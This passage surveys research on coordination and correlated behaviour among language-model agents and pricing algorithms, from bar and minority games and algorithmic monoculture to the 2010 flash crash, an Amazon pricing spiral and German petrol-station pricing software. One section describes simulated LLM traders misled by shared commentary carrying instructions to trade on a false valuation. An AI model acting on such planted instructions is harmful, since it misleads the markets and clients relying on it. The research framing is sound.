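Another prompt told agents that everyone would gain if all bids fell together. It advised them to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids from others, and punish any agent that took advantage. With this prompt, two agents approached the best joint result. In one run of the quantity game, both agents started at 5, one dropped to 4 in the second round, and both had reached 3.75 by the fifth. Cooperation weakened again near the end, when agents had few or no later rounds in which to benefit from it.

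Larger groups also learned to cooperate if each agent could see what every other agent had done. If the agents saw only the total, they behaved erratically, even though the total is enough to calculate an agent's payoff. Yao and colleagues found that the agents' reasoning relied heavily on fairness, which is hard to judge without seeing individual choices.

In both games, identical agents can all reason their way to the same amount and be in equilibrium. At the one-seat bar, identical agents can be in equilibrium only if they randomise. Success in Yao and colleagues' games therefore shows that the agents could find a good common choice and stick to it, but not that they could split between different choices. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) similarly concludes that agents relying on prompts alone have trouble reaching stable outcomes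 when the equilibrium requires randomising.

Agents can also overuse a shared resource when preserving it would require all of them to hold back. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had groups of four GPT, Gemini or Grok agents draw on a shared energy reserve that replenished itself. The prompt told each agent to keep its own operations running. Agents from all three model families preserved the reserve when demand was within its maximum replenishment rate, but overused it when demand exceeded that rate.

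### Capability and coordination

Johnson cites the higher overload of Mori and Johnson's larger models as support for the claim that more intelligence can make collective outcomes worse. Johnson's own five levels vary the diversity of the models, the learning rule and the grouping rule, but all the models are small, so the levels do not measure capability. The claim about capability therefore rests mainly on Mori and Johnson's comparison, with its mixed conditions.

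Other tests do not show a consistent effect. The largest Llama model in GAMA-Bench did badly because its agents stayed home, whereas Mori and Johnson's larger models went too often. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that models hosted by their developers did much better than small, locally run models in anti-coordination games between copies of the same model, but these games lasted one round, so the agents had nothing to learn from. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) reports that in a repeated minority game with 11 agents, any advantage of a stronger Gemini model over a weaker one disappeared as more agents used the stronger model.

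Some small models can divide tasks without negotiating. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to divide goals among themselves, and most conflicts involved two agents. Five of the seven models resolved more than 90% of conflicts in the first round, and one model with 12 billion parameters resolved 99%, but success varied considerably between models. The task also differs from the bar, where customers know nothing about each other that would help decide who should go.

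Newer models can also leave capacity unused. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) examines what agents do after a service recovers. In one condition, agents running a Haiku model all chose the recovered service nearly every time and completed about six of eight possible jobs, while agents running a model called Luna used both services and completed 7.5. In the other conditions, agents neglected the recovered service and completed only about two jobs, almost all at the other service.

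The wording of the task can have a similar effect. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had to present going to the bar as the desirable default, because otherwise nearly all of their ten agents stayed home. A comparison of two models under one prompt may therefore measure how each responds to the wording rather than how well it coordinates.

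Tests of more recent models often leave out competition for a limited resource. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but only in simplified games where all agents have the same goal. A clear test of how capability affects behaviour in the bar problem would change only the model and keep the prompt, history, payoffs, capacity and number of agents the same. It would also measure separately how often agents go to the bar and how strongly their choices are correlated, since either can cause overload.

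Such a test would also need larger groups. The bar experiments described here used at most 20 agents, and overload rates in small groups do not carry over directly to large ones. If each agent attends at random with probability one half, overload occurs in 31% of rounds with four agents and two places, and in 46% with 100 agents and 50 places, although in the larger group the excess is usually only a few agents.

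## When agents run the same or similar models

Attendance at the bar can vary more than the coin-flip benchmark only if people's choices are positively correlated. Many deployed agents run on the same few language models, so two agents that have never exchanged a message may still respond similarly to the same news. How much harm this does depends on how strongly their choices are correlated, how many agents there are, and whether the task rewards agreement.

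### The part that does not average out

Suppose that each of *N* agents takes an action with variance σ², and that the actions of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the total is the sum of *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average action:

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

As *N* grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² stays the same. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) call ρσ² a risk floor because adding more agents cannot reduce it.

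At a bar where each person goes 60% of the time, σ² is 0.24, and attendance has these standard deviations:

| Correlation between any two people | 100 people, 60 places | 10,000 people, 6,000 places |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 49 |
| 0.01 | 6.9 | 492 |
| 0.1 | 16.2 | 1,550 |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to detect by watching two customers for a few months, but in the larger crowd it makes the swings ten times as large as the coin-flip benchmark. An average correlation of only about 0.06 is enough to produce the standard deviation of 12.8 in Zambrano's rerun of Arthur's program. Mori and Johnson found small correlations among three or four language-model agents, but these are therefore reassuring only for groups of that size.

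Negative correlations reduce the swings in attendance, as when anti-crowds offset crowds in the minority game. But the average correlation over all pairs cannot fall below −1/(*N* − 1), the value at which attendance would not vary. For 100 people, this limit is about −0.01.

Copies of a model can make correlated choices even if each one randomises. Suppose 100 copies see the same attendance record, and each goes with probability 0.9 after half of the possible records and 0.3 after the other half. Once the record is fixed, they choose independently. Over many weeks, though, their shared probability has a variance of 0.09 and each copy's choice has a variance of 0.24, so the choices of any two copies have a correlation of 0.09/0.24, or 0.375. Attendance centres on 90 in some weeks and 30 in others, and its standard deviation is about 30.

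### Naming the same city or a different one

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how alike models are, and whether they can become more or less alike when it pays. They put 12 open questions to 301 people and 16 language models, such as to name a city, a colour or a positive number. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, or for giving a different one. People had other people as partners, and models had other models. Partners gave the same answer this often:

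| Task | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give any answer** | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| **Match the partner** | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| **Differ from the partner** | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models responded to the incentive. The number 1 made up 5.8% of their answers when they only had to name a number, and 78.8% when they had to match a partner. They were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. Two players who each drew at random from 25 equally likely answers would agree 4% of the time. To agree 27% of the time, they would have to draw from fewer than four.

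The models had plenty of valid answers. Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list 100, or as many as existed, and then pick one at random. Copies that did this agreed only 12% of the time. The models also seemed to understand the task, since their written reasoning about how to differ was mainly about choosing something obscure. But copies that look for an obscure city in the same way may well pick the same one.

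Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy reduced agreement by only two percentage points. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made copies better at differing but worse at matching. Even then, they were worse than people at differing. Copies also did much worse than people when each was assigned the age, occupation and other traits of a real participant. These results are averages, and models varied widely. When told to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time and copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

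In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw and colleagues told 13 models that the other player was running the same model. They scored the results on a scale where −1 is the worst joint outcome, 0 is the Nash equilibrium and +1 is the best joint outcome. Three Gemma models scored below −0.5 when the players needed to make different choices, but above zero when they needed to make the same choice. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 on both tasks.

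Independent copies with identical prompts could not score that high on choosing different options. If each copy picks one of two options with probability *p*, they match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is lowest, at one half, when both choose as if tossing a fair coin. Something must have distinguished the two copies, most likely that the program queried one as Player 1 and the other as Player 2. A capable model can turn such labels into a rule, for example that Player 1 takes the first option. The result shows that some models can use a difference between players when there is one, but the customers at the bar have no such difference to use.

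Sinishaw and colleagues also had the 11 open-weight models play in teams of two or three. With three options, most of the models did worse than the Nash equilibrium in nearly every type of game. The researchers left the two hosted models out of these games because of cost, so it is unclear whether their success would carry over to larger groups.

### When rivals use the same stronger model

These games lasted one round, so the copies could not discover that they were reasoning alike. In a repeated game, they share a record of results, which they could use to make either different choices or the same one. Chong and colleagues worked out what each possibility would imply for a minority game in which some agents run a stronger model and the rest a weaker one, then ran a pilot experiment.

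Their analysis starts from a single history of recent winners. After it, the weaker agents lean slightly towards one side, each choosing that side with probability ½ + ε. The stronger agents spot the lean, and each chooses the opposite side with probability *q*. On average, a weaker agent then adds 2ε to the vote for the crowd's side, and a stronger agent takes away 2*q* − 1. If *f* is the share of stronger agents, the two groups balance when 2ε(1 − *f*) = (2*q* − 1)*f*, which gives the threshold

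*f*\* = 2ε / (2ε + 2*q* − 1).

With ε = 0.1 and *q* = 0.8, each weaker agent contributes 0.2 and each stronger agent −0.6, so the threshold share of stronger agents is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In a population of 100, 75 weaker agents contribute 15 and 25 stronger agents contribute −15, which cancel. As long as fewer than a quarter of the agents are strong, the crowd's side remains the majority and the opposite side wins. Winners get +1 and losers −1, so in a very large population the stronger agents score 0.8 more per round than the weaker ones.

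Above the threshold, the outcome depends on whether the stronger agents herd or share the minority side. If they herd, they all keep opposing the crowd and become the majority themselves. Their advantage of 0.8 immediately becomes a disadvantage of 0.8, and they lose more the more reliable their model is. If they share the minority side, just enough of them choose it to fill it, and the rest choose the other side. They then keep an advantage of 2ε/*f*, which is 0.4 when half the population is strong. This advantage no longer depends on *q*, so a better model would not increase it.

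The pilot had 11 agents, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the stronger model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker one. In each round the agents saw the last three winning sides and their own recent choices and payoffs. Each run lasted 100 rounds, of which Chong and colleagues analysed the last 50, and they did one to three runs for each mix of models. They estimated ε as 0.039 from groups of weaker agents only, and *q* as 0.737 from groups with a single stronger agent. These values put the threshold at 0.14. The table compares the stronger agents' measured advantage per round with what several assumptions predict for 11 agents:

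| Stronger agents (share) | Measured | Herding | Sharing | Common rule that ignores the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.09) | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| 2 (0.18) | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| 3 (0.27) | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| 6 (0.55) | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.28 |

The stronger agents' advantage vanished when they made up about 0.13 of the group, a figure interpolated between the results for one and two stronger agents. It had clearly reversed at a share of 0.55. These results are close to the herding predictions and far from the sharing ones. Even a lone stronger agent lost 0.13 per round, while the weaker agents around it each lost 0.25, about what each would lose in a group of 11 coin-flippers. In a group of only stronger agents, each lost 0.40.

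The volatility of that last group closely matches the variance formula. Its 11 agents had an average pairwise correlation of 0.16, so σ²/*N* should be 1 + 10 × 0.16, or 2.6, and the measured value was 2.59. If 101 agents had the same average correlation, σ²/*N* would be 17.

The last column of the table is a control in which the stronger agents follow a common rule unrelated to what the weaker agents do. Six agents out of 11 who follow one rule will be the majority whichever option it selects, so they lose almost as much as if they had correctly predicted the other agents' choices. The reversal therefore shows that the stronger agents acted alike, but not that they predicted what the others would do.

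The lone agent's advantage is better evidence that the model detects the crowd's lean, because a rule that ignored the crowd would have gained almost nothing. But the advantage was smaller than its standard error of 0.13. Overall, the stronger agents opposed the crowd's lean 54% of the time, compared with a predicted 60% if they were detecting it and 50% if they were not. The lean was also small, and in simulations, weaker agents with no lean at all produced an average estimated ε of 0.022. The close match between the predicted and measured thresholds deserves caution too, because the data are consistent with a predicted value anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25.

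### A private random number

Copies that cannot communicate could still avoid crowding by randomising. Chong and colleagues tested this by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt every round. The agents knew that no other player could see their number and that they could use or ignore it.

The correlation between stronger agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 when there were two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 when there were six, but it barely changed when there were three. The stronger agents did not regain their advantage. With six of them, the loss shrank from 0.33 to 0.24, but only one run had this combination. The lone stronger agent went from an advantage of 0.11 without the number to a disadvantage of 0.04 with it.

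The theory suggests one reason. If each stronger agent replaces its choice with a coin flip a fraction *r* of the time, the group stays out of the majority only when

*r* > 1 − 2ε(1 − *f*) / ((2*q* − 1)*f*).

With ε = 0.1 and *q* = 0.8, no randomising is necessary at a share of 0.25, but two-thirds of the choices must be coin flips at a share of 0.5, and 96% at a share of 0.9. A lone agent loses its advantage if it flips coins, while a large group still crowds together if it flips too few. To choose the right rate, an agent must know how many others use the same model, which the prompt did not include.

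The agents also made little use of the number. The stronger agents followed the rule of choosing side A when the number was below one half in 58% of cases and the weaker ones in 52%, compared with 50% by chance, even though the weaker agents mentioned the number in 88% of their explanations. Yet a group of only weaker agents became steadier, with σ²/*N* falling from 1.00 to 0.67. This is less than independent coin flips would produce, so the number must have affected their behaviour in some way other than by randomising their choices.

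### Why everyone may choose the same model anyway

An agent's owner sees only their own results. Switching to a stronger model may improve those results while few rivals have it, but each switch brings the group closer to the point where the model is a handicap. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, they proved that a shared algorithm can leave everybody worse off even when it is more accurate than what it replaces.

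"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" models two firms that each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a common algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant on its list who is still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the runner-up from a list whose errors have already affected the first choice. If it had made its own list, it would have had an independent ranking of the remaining applicants.

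The theorem assumes that an independent ranking has value, meaning that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, the top applicant on either list is on average better than the second on that list. It also assumes that a firm does better when its rival chooses less accurately, because more good applicants remain. Under these conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does best to use the algorithm whatever the other does, even though the two would together hire better people if both ranked applicants themselves. This happens only if the algorithm is no more than modestly better than the firms' own rankings. If it were nearly perfect, its second choice really would be the second-best applicant, and sharing it would do no harm.

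Ballestero and colleagues give an example in which the loss comes from correlation alone. Half the applicants are highly productive, and two firms each hire a quarter of the applicants. Each firm can judge applicants by CVs or letters of recommendation, which are equally informative but contain separate errors. If both firms read the CVs, together they hire the top half of a single noisy ranking, and 69% of their employees are highly productive. If one firm reads CVs and the other reads letters, 73% of their employees are highly productive.

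A gap of four percentage points is real but modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on how much welfare a hiring market with shared advice can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem shows that a loss can occur but does not show that it must be large. Shared predictions also do less harm in hiring than at the bar, because a firm that uses the same list as its rival still gets the next applicant, whereas a customer who uses the same forecast as everyone else finds the bar crowded.

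### How different are different models?

Using models from several companies can reduce correlation. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, it cut agreement from 27% to 8% among agents that were trying to differ from each other. But much of the other evidence is about wrong answers to fixed questions, and models from different companies still share many of those.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because an accurate model's few remaining errors tend to be on questions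 with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, where other accurate models would choose the same option. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that failing models chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using real CVs. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none.

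The variance formula also shows how many independent opinions a group of correlated ones is worth. *N* opinions with correlation ρ average out as well as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and this number can never exceed 1/ρ. Guneet Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent ones and sets a limit of about 2.6 however many similar models join the panel. Majority voting got 72.0% of the answers right, practically the same as the best single model, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%.

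Switching to a different family of models lowers the correlation between errors only modestly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%, and one of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. The measured rates were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with another method of reading the models' judgements, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse. Using a model from another family can bring no benefit if that model makes more mistakes.

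Average correlation also doesn't show how often all the agents do the same thing, which matters when they share a resource. Suppose three agents each go to the bar half the time, and the number who go is always odd. Any two of them are uncorrelated, and the variance of attendance is the same as for independent coin flips, but all three go on a quarter of nights rather than an eighth. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a pattern of this kind in 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that an observer who measures only pairs may underestimate how often everyone does the same thing.

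### Traders who share a mistake

Models that make similar errors on a test may not act alike in a market, so Ross and colleagues measured trading decisions directly. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a stock's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. Every trader should respond to the gap in the same direction, so the researchers first removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained, then calculated how strongly the remainders correlated between each pair of models.

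The remainders were more strongly correlated in pairs of more capable models. Ross and colleagues measured capability by a knowledge test and by users' votes in a public comparison of chatbots, and each measure accounted for about half of the variation in correlation between pairs. Averaging over more and more models could reduce the variance of the remainder only from 0.021 to 0.010, which implies a correlation of almost 0.5.

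The evidence for the link with capability is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. The seven models form 21 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each model appears in six of them. One weak model with unusual trading habits would therefore produce six low correlations. The study also found no significant effect of sharing a provider, but it lists only two models from each company, so at most three of the 21 pairs could have shared a provider. The correlations may also overstate how alike individual agents are, because Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model to every scenario, which removes much of the random variation between single trades.

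They then simulated a market in which traders running one of three language models replaced some or all of the random traders. The stock's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely when there were more language-model traders. With no random traders left, the average error was 1.33 for the model that traded most aggressively on the gap between price and true value, and 2.10 for the most cautious one. Similarity helped here because the traders' shared response was correct. If half of them had sold while the stock was too cheap, the price would have taken longer to rise to its true value.

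The result reversed when every trader received misleading commentary. In each round, all eight comments claimed that the displayed estimate of the stock's value was 25–30% too high. If the estimate was 120 and the price was 100, a trader who believed the comments would have valued the stock at about 92 to 96 and sold, when buying was correct. In markets with only language-model traders, the average error was five to seven times that of a market of random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% under neutral commentary to 68%, 54% and 42% for the three models.

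This experiment shows the effect of a shared false belief, but not whether the traders shared it because they ran the same model or because they read the same comments. Each simulated market contained only one model, and every trader read the same comments, which contained instructions to trade on the lower estimate. Traders running a mixture of models, or human traders, might have made the same mistake. Repeating the experiment with mixed models, or with different comments for different traders, would show how much each factor contributes.

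Another simulation, in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Saurabh Kohli, 2026), suggests that the model may not be the most dangerous thing that agents share. It modelled investment assistants that serve many clients through a few model providers of unequal size. When one provider had about 80% of chatbot use, a recent level, the assistants' opinions were equivalent to only about 2.0 independent ones, however many clients they served. Spreading the clients evenly over a very large number of providers would raise this only to 3.5, because the providers' models also agree with one another.

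Yet diversifying providers left the worst market-wide sell-offs almost unchanged. The assistants' shared opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another. The sell-offs came from automatic rules that cut every kind of holding after losses or when volatility rose, and these rules would have acted together whichever model gave the advice. To judge how dangerous a population's similarity is, an observer therefore has to measure how correlated the harmful actions are, and these may come from software around the model rather than the model itself.

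## Records of deployed adaptive systems

In Saurabh Kohli's simulation, the worst sell-offs came from automatic rules that never learn. Real markets contain many such rules alongside software that does learn, and the two can be hard for outsiders to tell apart because both react to new data. Only the learning software changes how it reacts when its results are poor. Researchers who study deployed systems usually have records of prices and trades but not the software behind them, and they depend on comparisons that happen to arise in the market.

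### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered almost all of it in the next fifteen. No economic news explained either move. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) note in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* that anyone who looked only at the day's opening and closing prices would have missed these swings.

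The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the official account in September 2010 in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. It centres on the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, when traders were already nervous, a large mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

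This target made the program sell faster as the market grew busier. Trading over the previous three days had averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that volume, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and taken more than two hours to finish. Instead, it sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, roughly five times as fast.

The program's own sales also added to the volume. Suppose buyers resell each contract nine times before it reaches someone who keeps it. Every contract the program sells then adds ten to the volume, which leads the program to sell another 0.9 contracts in the next minute. As this repeats, volume rises to ten times what it would have been without the program. With eleven resales, each contract the program sold would lead it to sell more than one in the next minute, and volume would keep growing. These numbers are illustrative, but a fixed rule can produce accelerating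 sales in this way without any learning.

By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. Many individual shares kept falling, partly because of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40.

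### What the trading records show

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, examined every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, using codes that identified more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but held little at any time. They classified the 16 busiest of these accounts as high-frequency traders and the others, nearly 200, as market makers. They used only the three days before the crash to classify both groups, so an account's behaviour during the crash could not affect its category. The 16 high-frequency traders accounted for about a third of trading on those three days.

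They then compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with price changes in the same second and the previous 20 seconds. The relationship changed for market makers when prices collapsed, but not for high-frequency traders.

Neither group was willing to hold enough contracts to absorb the sale. The high-frequency traders' combined net holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers' never exceeded 1,500. Shortly before the five-second halt, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell sharply again. Two thousand contracts had been about 20 seconds' worth of trading on the previous days, but by the time of the halt that was almost twice the number of buy orders left, so the same trading habits could do much more damage than usual.

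The unchanged relationship between holdings and prices gives no sign that high-frequency traders were revising their strategies during the crash. It doesn't show how they had arrived at those strategies, which the traders may have spent months testing and replacing. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no conclusion about cause, because holdings and prices affect each other. Their records contain only completed trades, so they cannot show who withdrew buy orders, or when.

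### Rival explanations

In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing orders to mislead others, with no intention of trading. Sarao admitted this the following year, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). His program placed four to six very large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. On the day of the crash, it modified its orders more than 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. The orders made up 20–29% of all E-mini sell orders on the exchange.

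Aldrich and colleagues tried to measure the effect of Sarao's orders on prices, which his admission in court had not established. They used the complete record of orders on several sample days to test whether an excess of sell orders away from the current price predicted a fall, and found little or no relationship. They concluded that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that unsettled market conditions combined with the mutual fund's sale were enough to explain it. The timing also counts against Sarao's program as the immediate trigger, since it cancelled its orders at 2:40, just before the steepest fall. But Aldrich and colleagues could not rule out that some trading programs reacted to such orders, because nobody outside the firms knew how those programs worked.

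Details of the mutual fund's sale are also disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller never placed orders that would trade immediately. The economists Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the seller's data, found that half of its orders were of this kind.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen offers a further explanation, which is that arbitrage between exchanges failed. Arbitrageurs normally keep the prices of near-identical products together by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. Just before the crash, prices of the same shares drifted apart between exchanges, and the shares where this happened first were the first to crash. Because arbitrage no longer linked the exchanges, the mutual fund could sell only to buyers in one market. Yueshen estimates that this cost the fund between $98.6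 million and $229.8 million. The underlying paper, *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, describes the evidence only as "suggestive". Arbitrage may have failed because traders were already withdrawing for some other reason.

The recovery has two possible, nearly simultaneous causes: the five-second halt and the labelling of late trades on a public data feed. The feed had been reporting trades in a popular S&P 500 fund with a growing delay. Aldrich and colleagues found that when the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these trades as late, and prices immediately started to recover. Traders may have come back because they could now tell which prices were out of date. An experimenter could separate the two causes by repeating the afternoon with the halt and no labels, but the historical record contains only one run, in which both occurred.

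Aldrich and colleagues compared the crash with the afternoon of 9 August 2011, when the E-mini exchange handled its highest message traffic to that date. Trading volume built up similarly on both days, and prices moved similarly apart from the crash and rebound. Someone watching only volume and prices would have had little reason to expect a crash on one day and not the other.

The amount of selling predicts the size of a crash better than its timing. Kyle and Obizhaeva compared the sizes of several historical crashes with a model's predictions. The 2010 fall was somewhat larger than predicted, perhaps because the selling was too fast. The 1929 crash was somewhat smaller, and they suggest slower selling as one reason. The mutual fund's sale is therefore the best-supported trigger of the 2010 crash, but no study has shown that learning played any part in it.

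### Two booksellers on Amazon

The rules behind a more unusual price rise were much easier to identify. In the spring of 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 (Eisen, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011). Amazon let outside sellers use algorithms that took account of other sellers' prices, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011).

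Adweek quotes the pattern that Eisen found by checking the prices over the following days. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

At this rate, prices double about every three days, and a book that started at $100 would pass $1.7 million in 42 days. Ten rounds and one last increase by bordeebook raise the price from the $1,730,045.91 to almost exactly $23,698,655.93, the peak that The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) reported for 18 April. Profnath then noticed and lowered its price.

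Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath slightly undercut its only rival, bordeebook, by charging 0.9983 times its price. Lu, who reposted part of Eisen's account on a forum, quotes a guess that bordeebook probably did not own the book and had to charge enough to buy profnath's copy and resell it at a profit. Since neither rule had an upper limit, any bordeebook markup above 0.17% over profnath's price would make both prices rise forever.

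The two programs did not use induction, since both kept applying their rules after the price became absurd. The prices were not chaotic either, because starting 1% higher would only have made every later price 1% higher. Anyone who knew the two multipliers could have forecast the whole path. The result surprised people because nobody had considered how the rules would interact. The causal evidence is unusually good, since two constants reproduce the recorded prices, but a single anecdote cannot show how often such spirals occur.

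### Repricing tools

Larger data sets show that automatic pricing rules can also push prices down. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* reports that online sellers who started using repricing tools cut their prices by about 17%, and prices in their markets fell by about 10%. Sellers choose when to adopt a tool, so tougher competition that began before they adopted it may explain part of the fall.

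The companies that make repricing tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a price to encourage rivals to raise theirs. When one of these strategies was introduced in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. Prices in such markets move in cycles, as sellers undercut one another until a reset raises the price again. These cycles were rare in the data, even among products chosen because at least one seller used a repricing tool.

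A program that resets prices can follow a fixed rule, and the learning may take place at the company that wrote it. The programmers saw that simple undercutting led to price wars and replaced it with a more profitable strategy. Price records alone would not show whether a person or a program made that change.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence on software that may learn for itself comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how stations' profit margins changed after pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations must disclose their prices, so the researchers had detailed data on many local markets and could compare those with the software to those without it.

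The researchers did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from changes in pricing. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, the researchers looked for the week of the sharpest change in each of four measures: how many times a day it changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

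Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that affect profits, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted whether each station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had done so. A brand's headquarters may help pay for the software, which gives stations a reason to adopt it that is unrelated to local conditions. This method would still mislead if headquarters changed other pricing policies at the same time.

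Adopting the software raised margins by about 15% on average, but stations without local competitors saw no increase, even though software that only predicted demand better should have helped them too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40%.

Clark and Ershov also report that in markets where every station had adopted, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This could keep prices high by making price cuts less profitable. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, earning €100 an hour. One cuts its price by a cent, takes all the other's customers and earns €180 an hour until the rival matches the cut, after which both earn €90. If the rival takes five hours to respond, the first station gains €400. It then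 earns €10 an hour less than before the cut, so it loses that gain after 40 hours. If the rival responds in three minutes, the first station gains only €4 and loses it after 24 minutes.

Petrol stations face a different problem from customers at the bar, because each station does better when its rivals also keep prices high. Learning can therefore lead them to a stable common policy. The German study found higher average margins rather than a crash or a runaway price. Prices still moved, and the study identified adopters partly by their more frequent price changes.

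### Learning or fast matching?

Assad and colleagues' 2020 draft contains the main evidence that the software learned to avoid competition. Margins did not start to rise until about a year after adoption, which the researchers interpreted as the time the algorithms needed to train. The draft identified adopters using three habits instead of four and an eight-week window. It estimated that 30% of stations adopted the software and that margins rose by 12%, both of which differ from the later estimates. The overall pattern was the same, but the size of the effect clearly depends on how researchers identify adopters.

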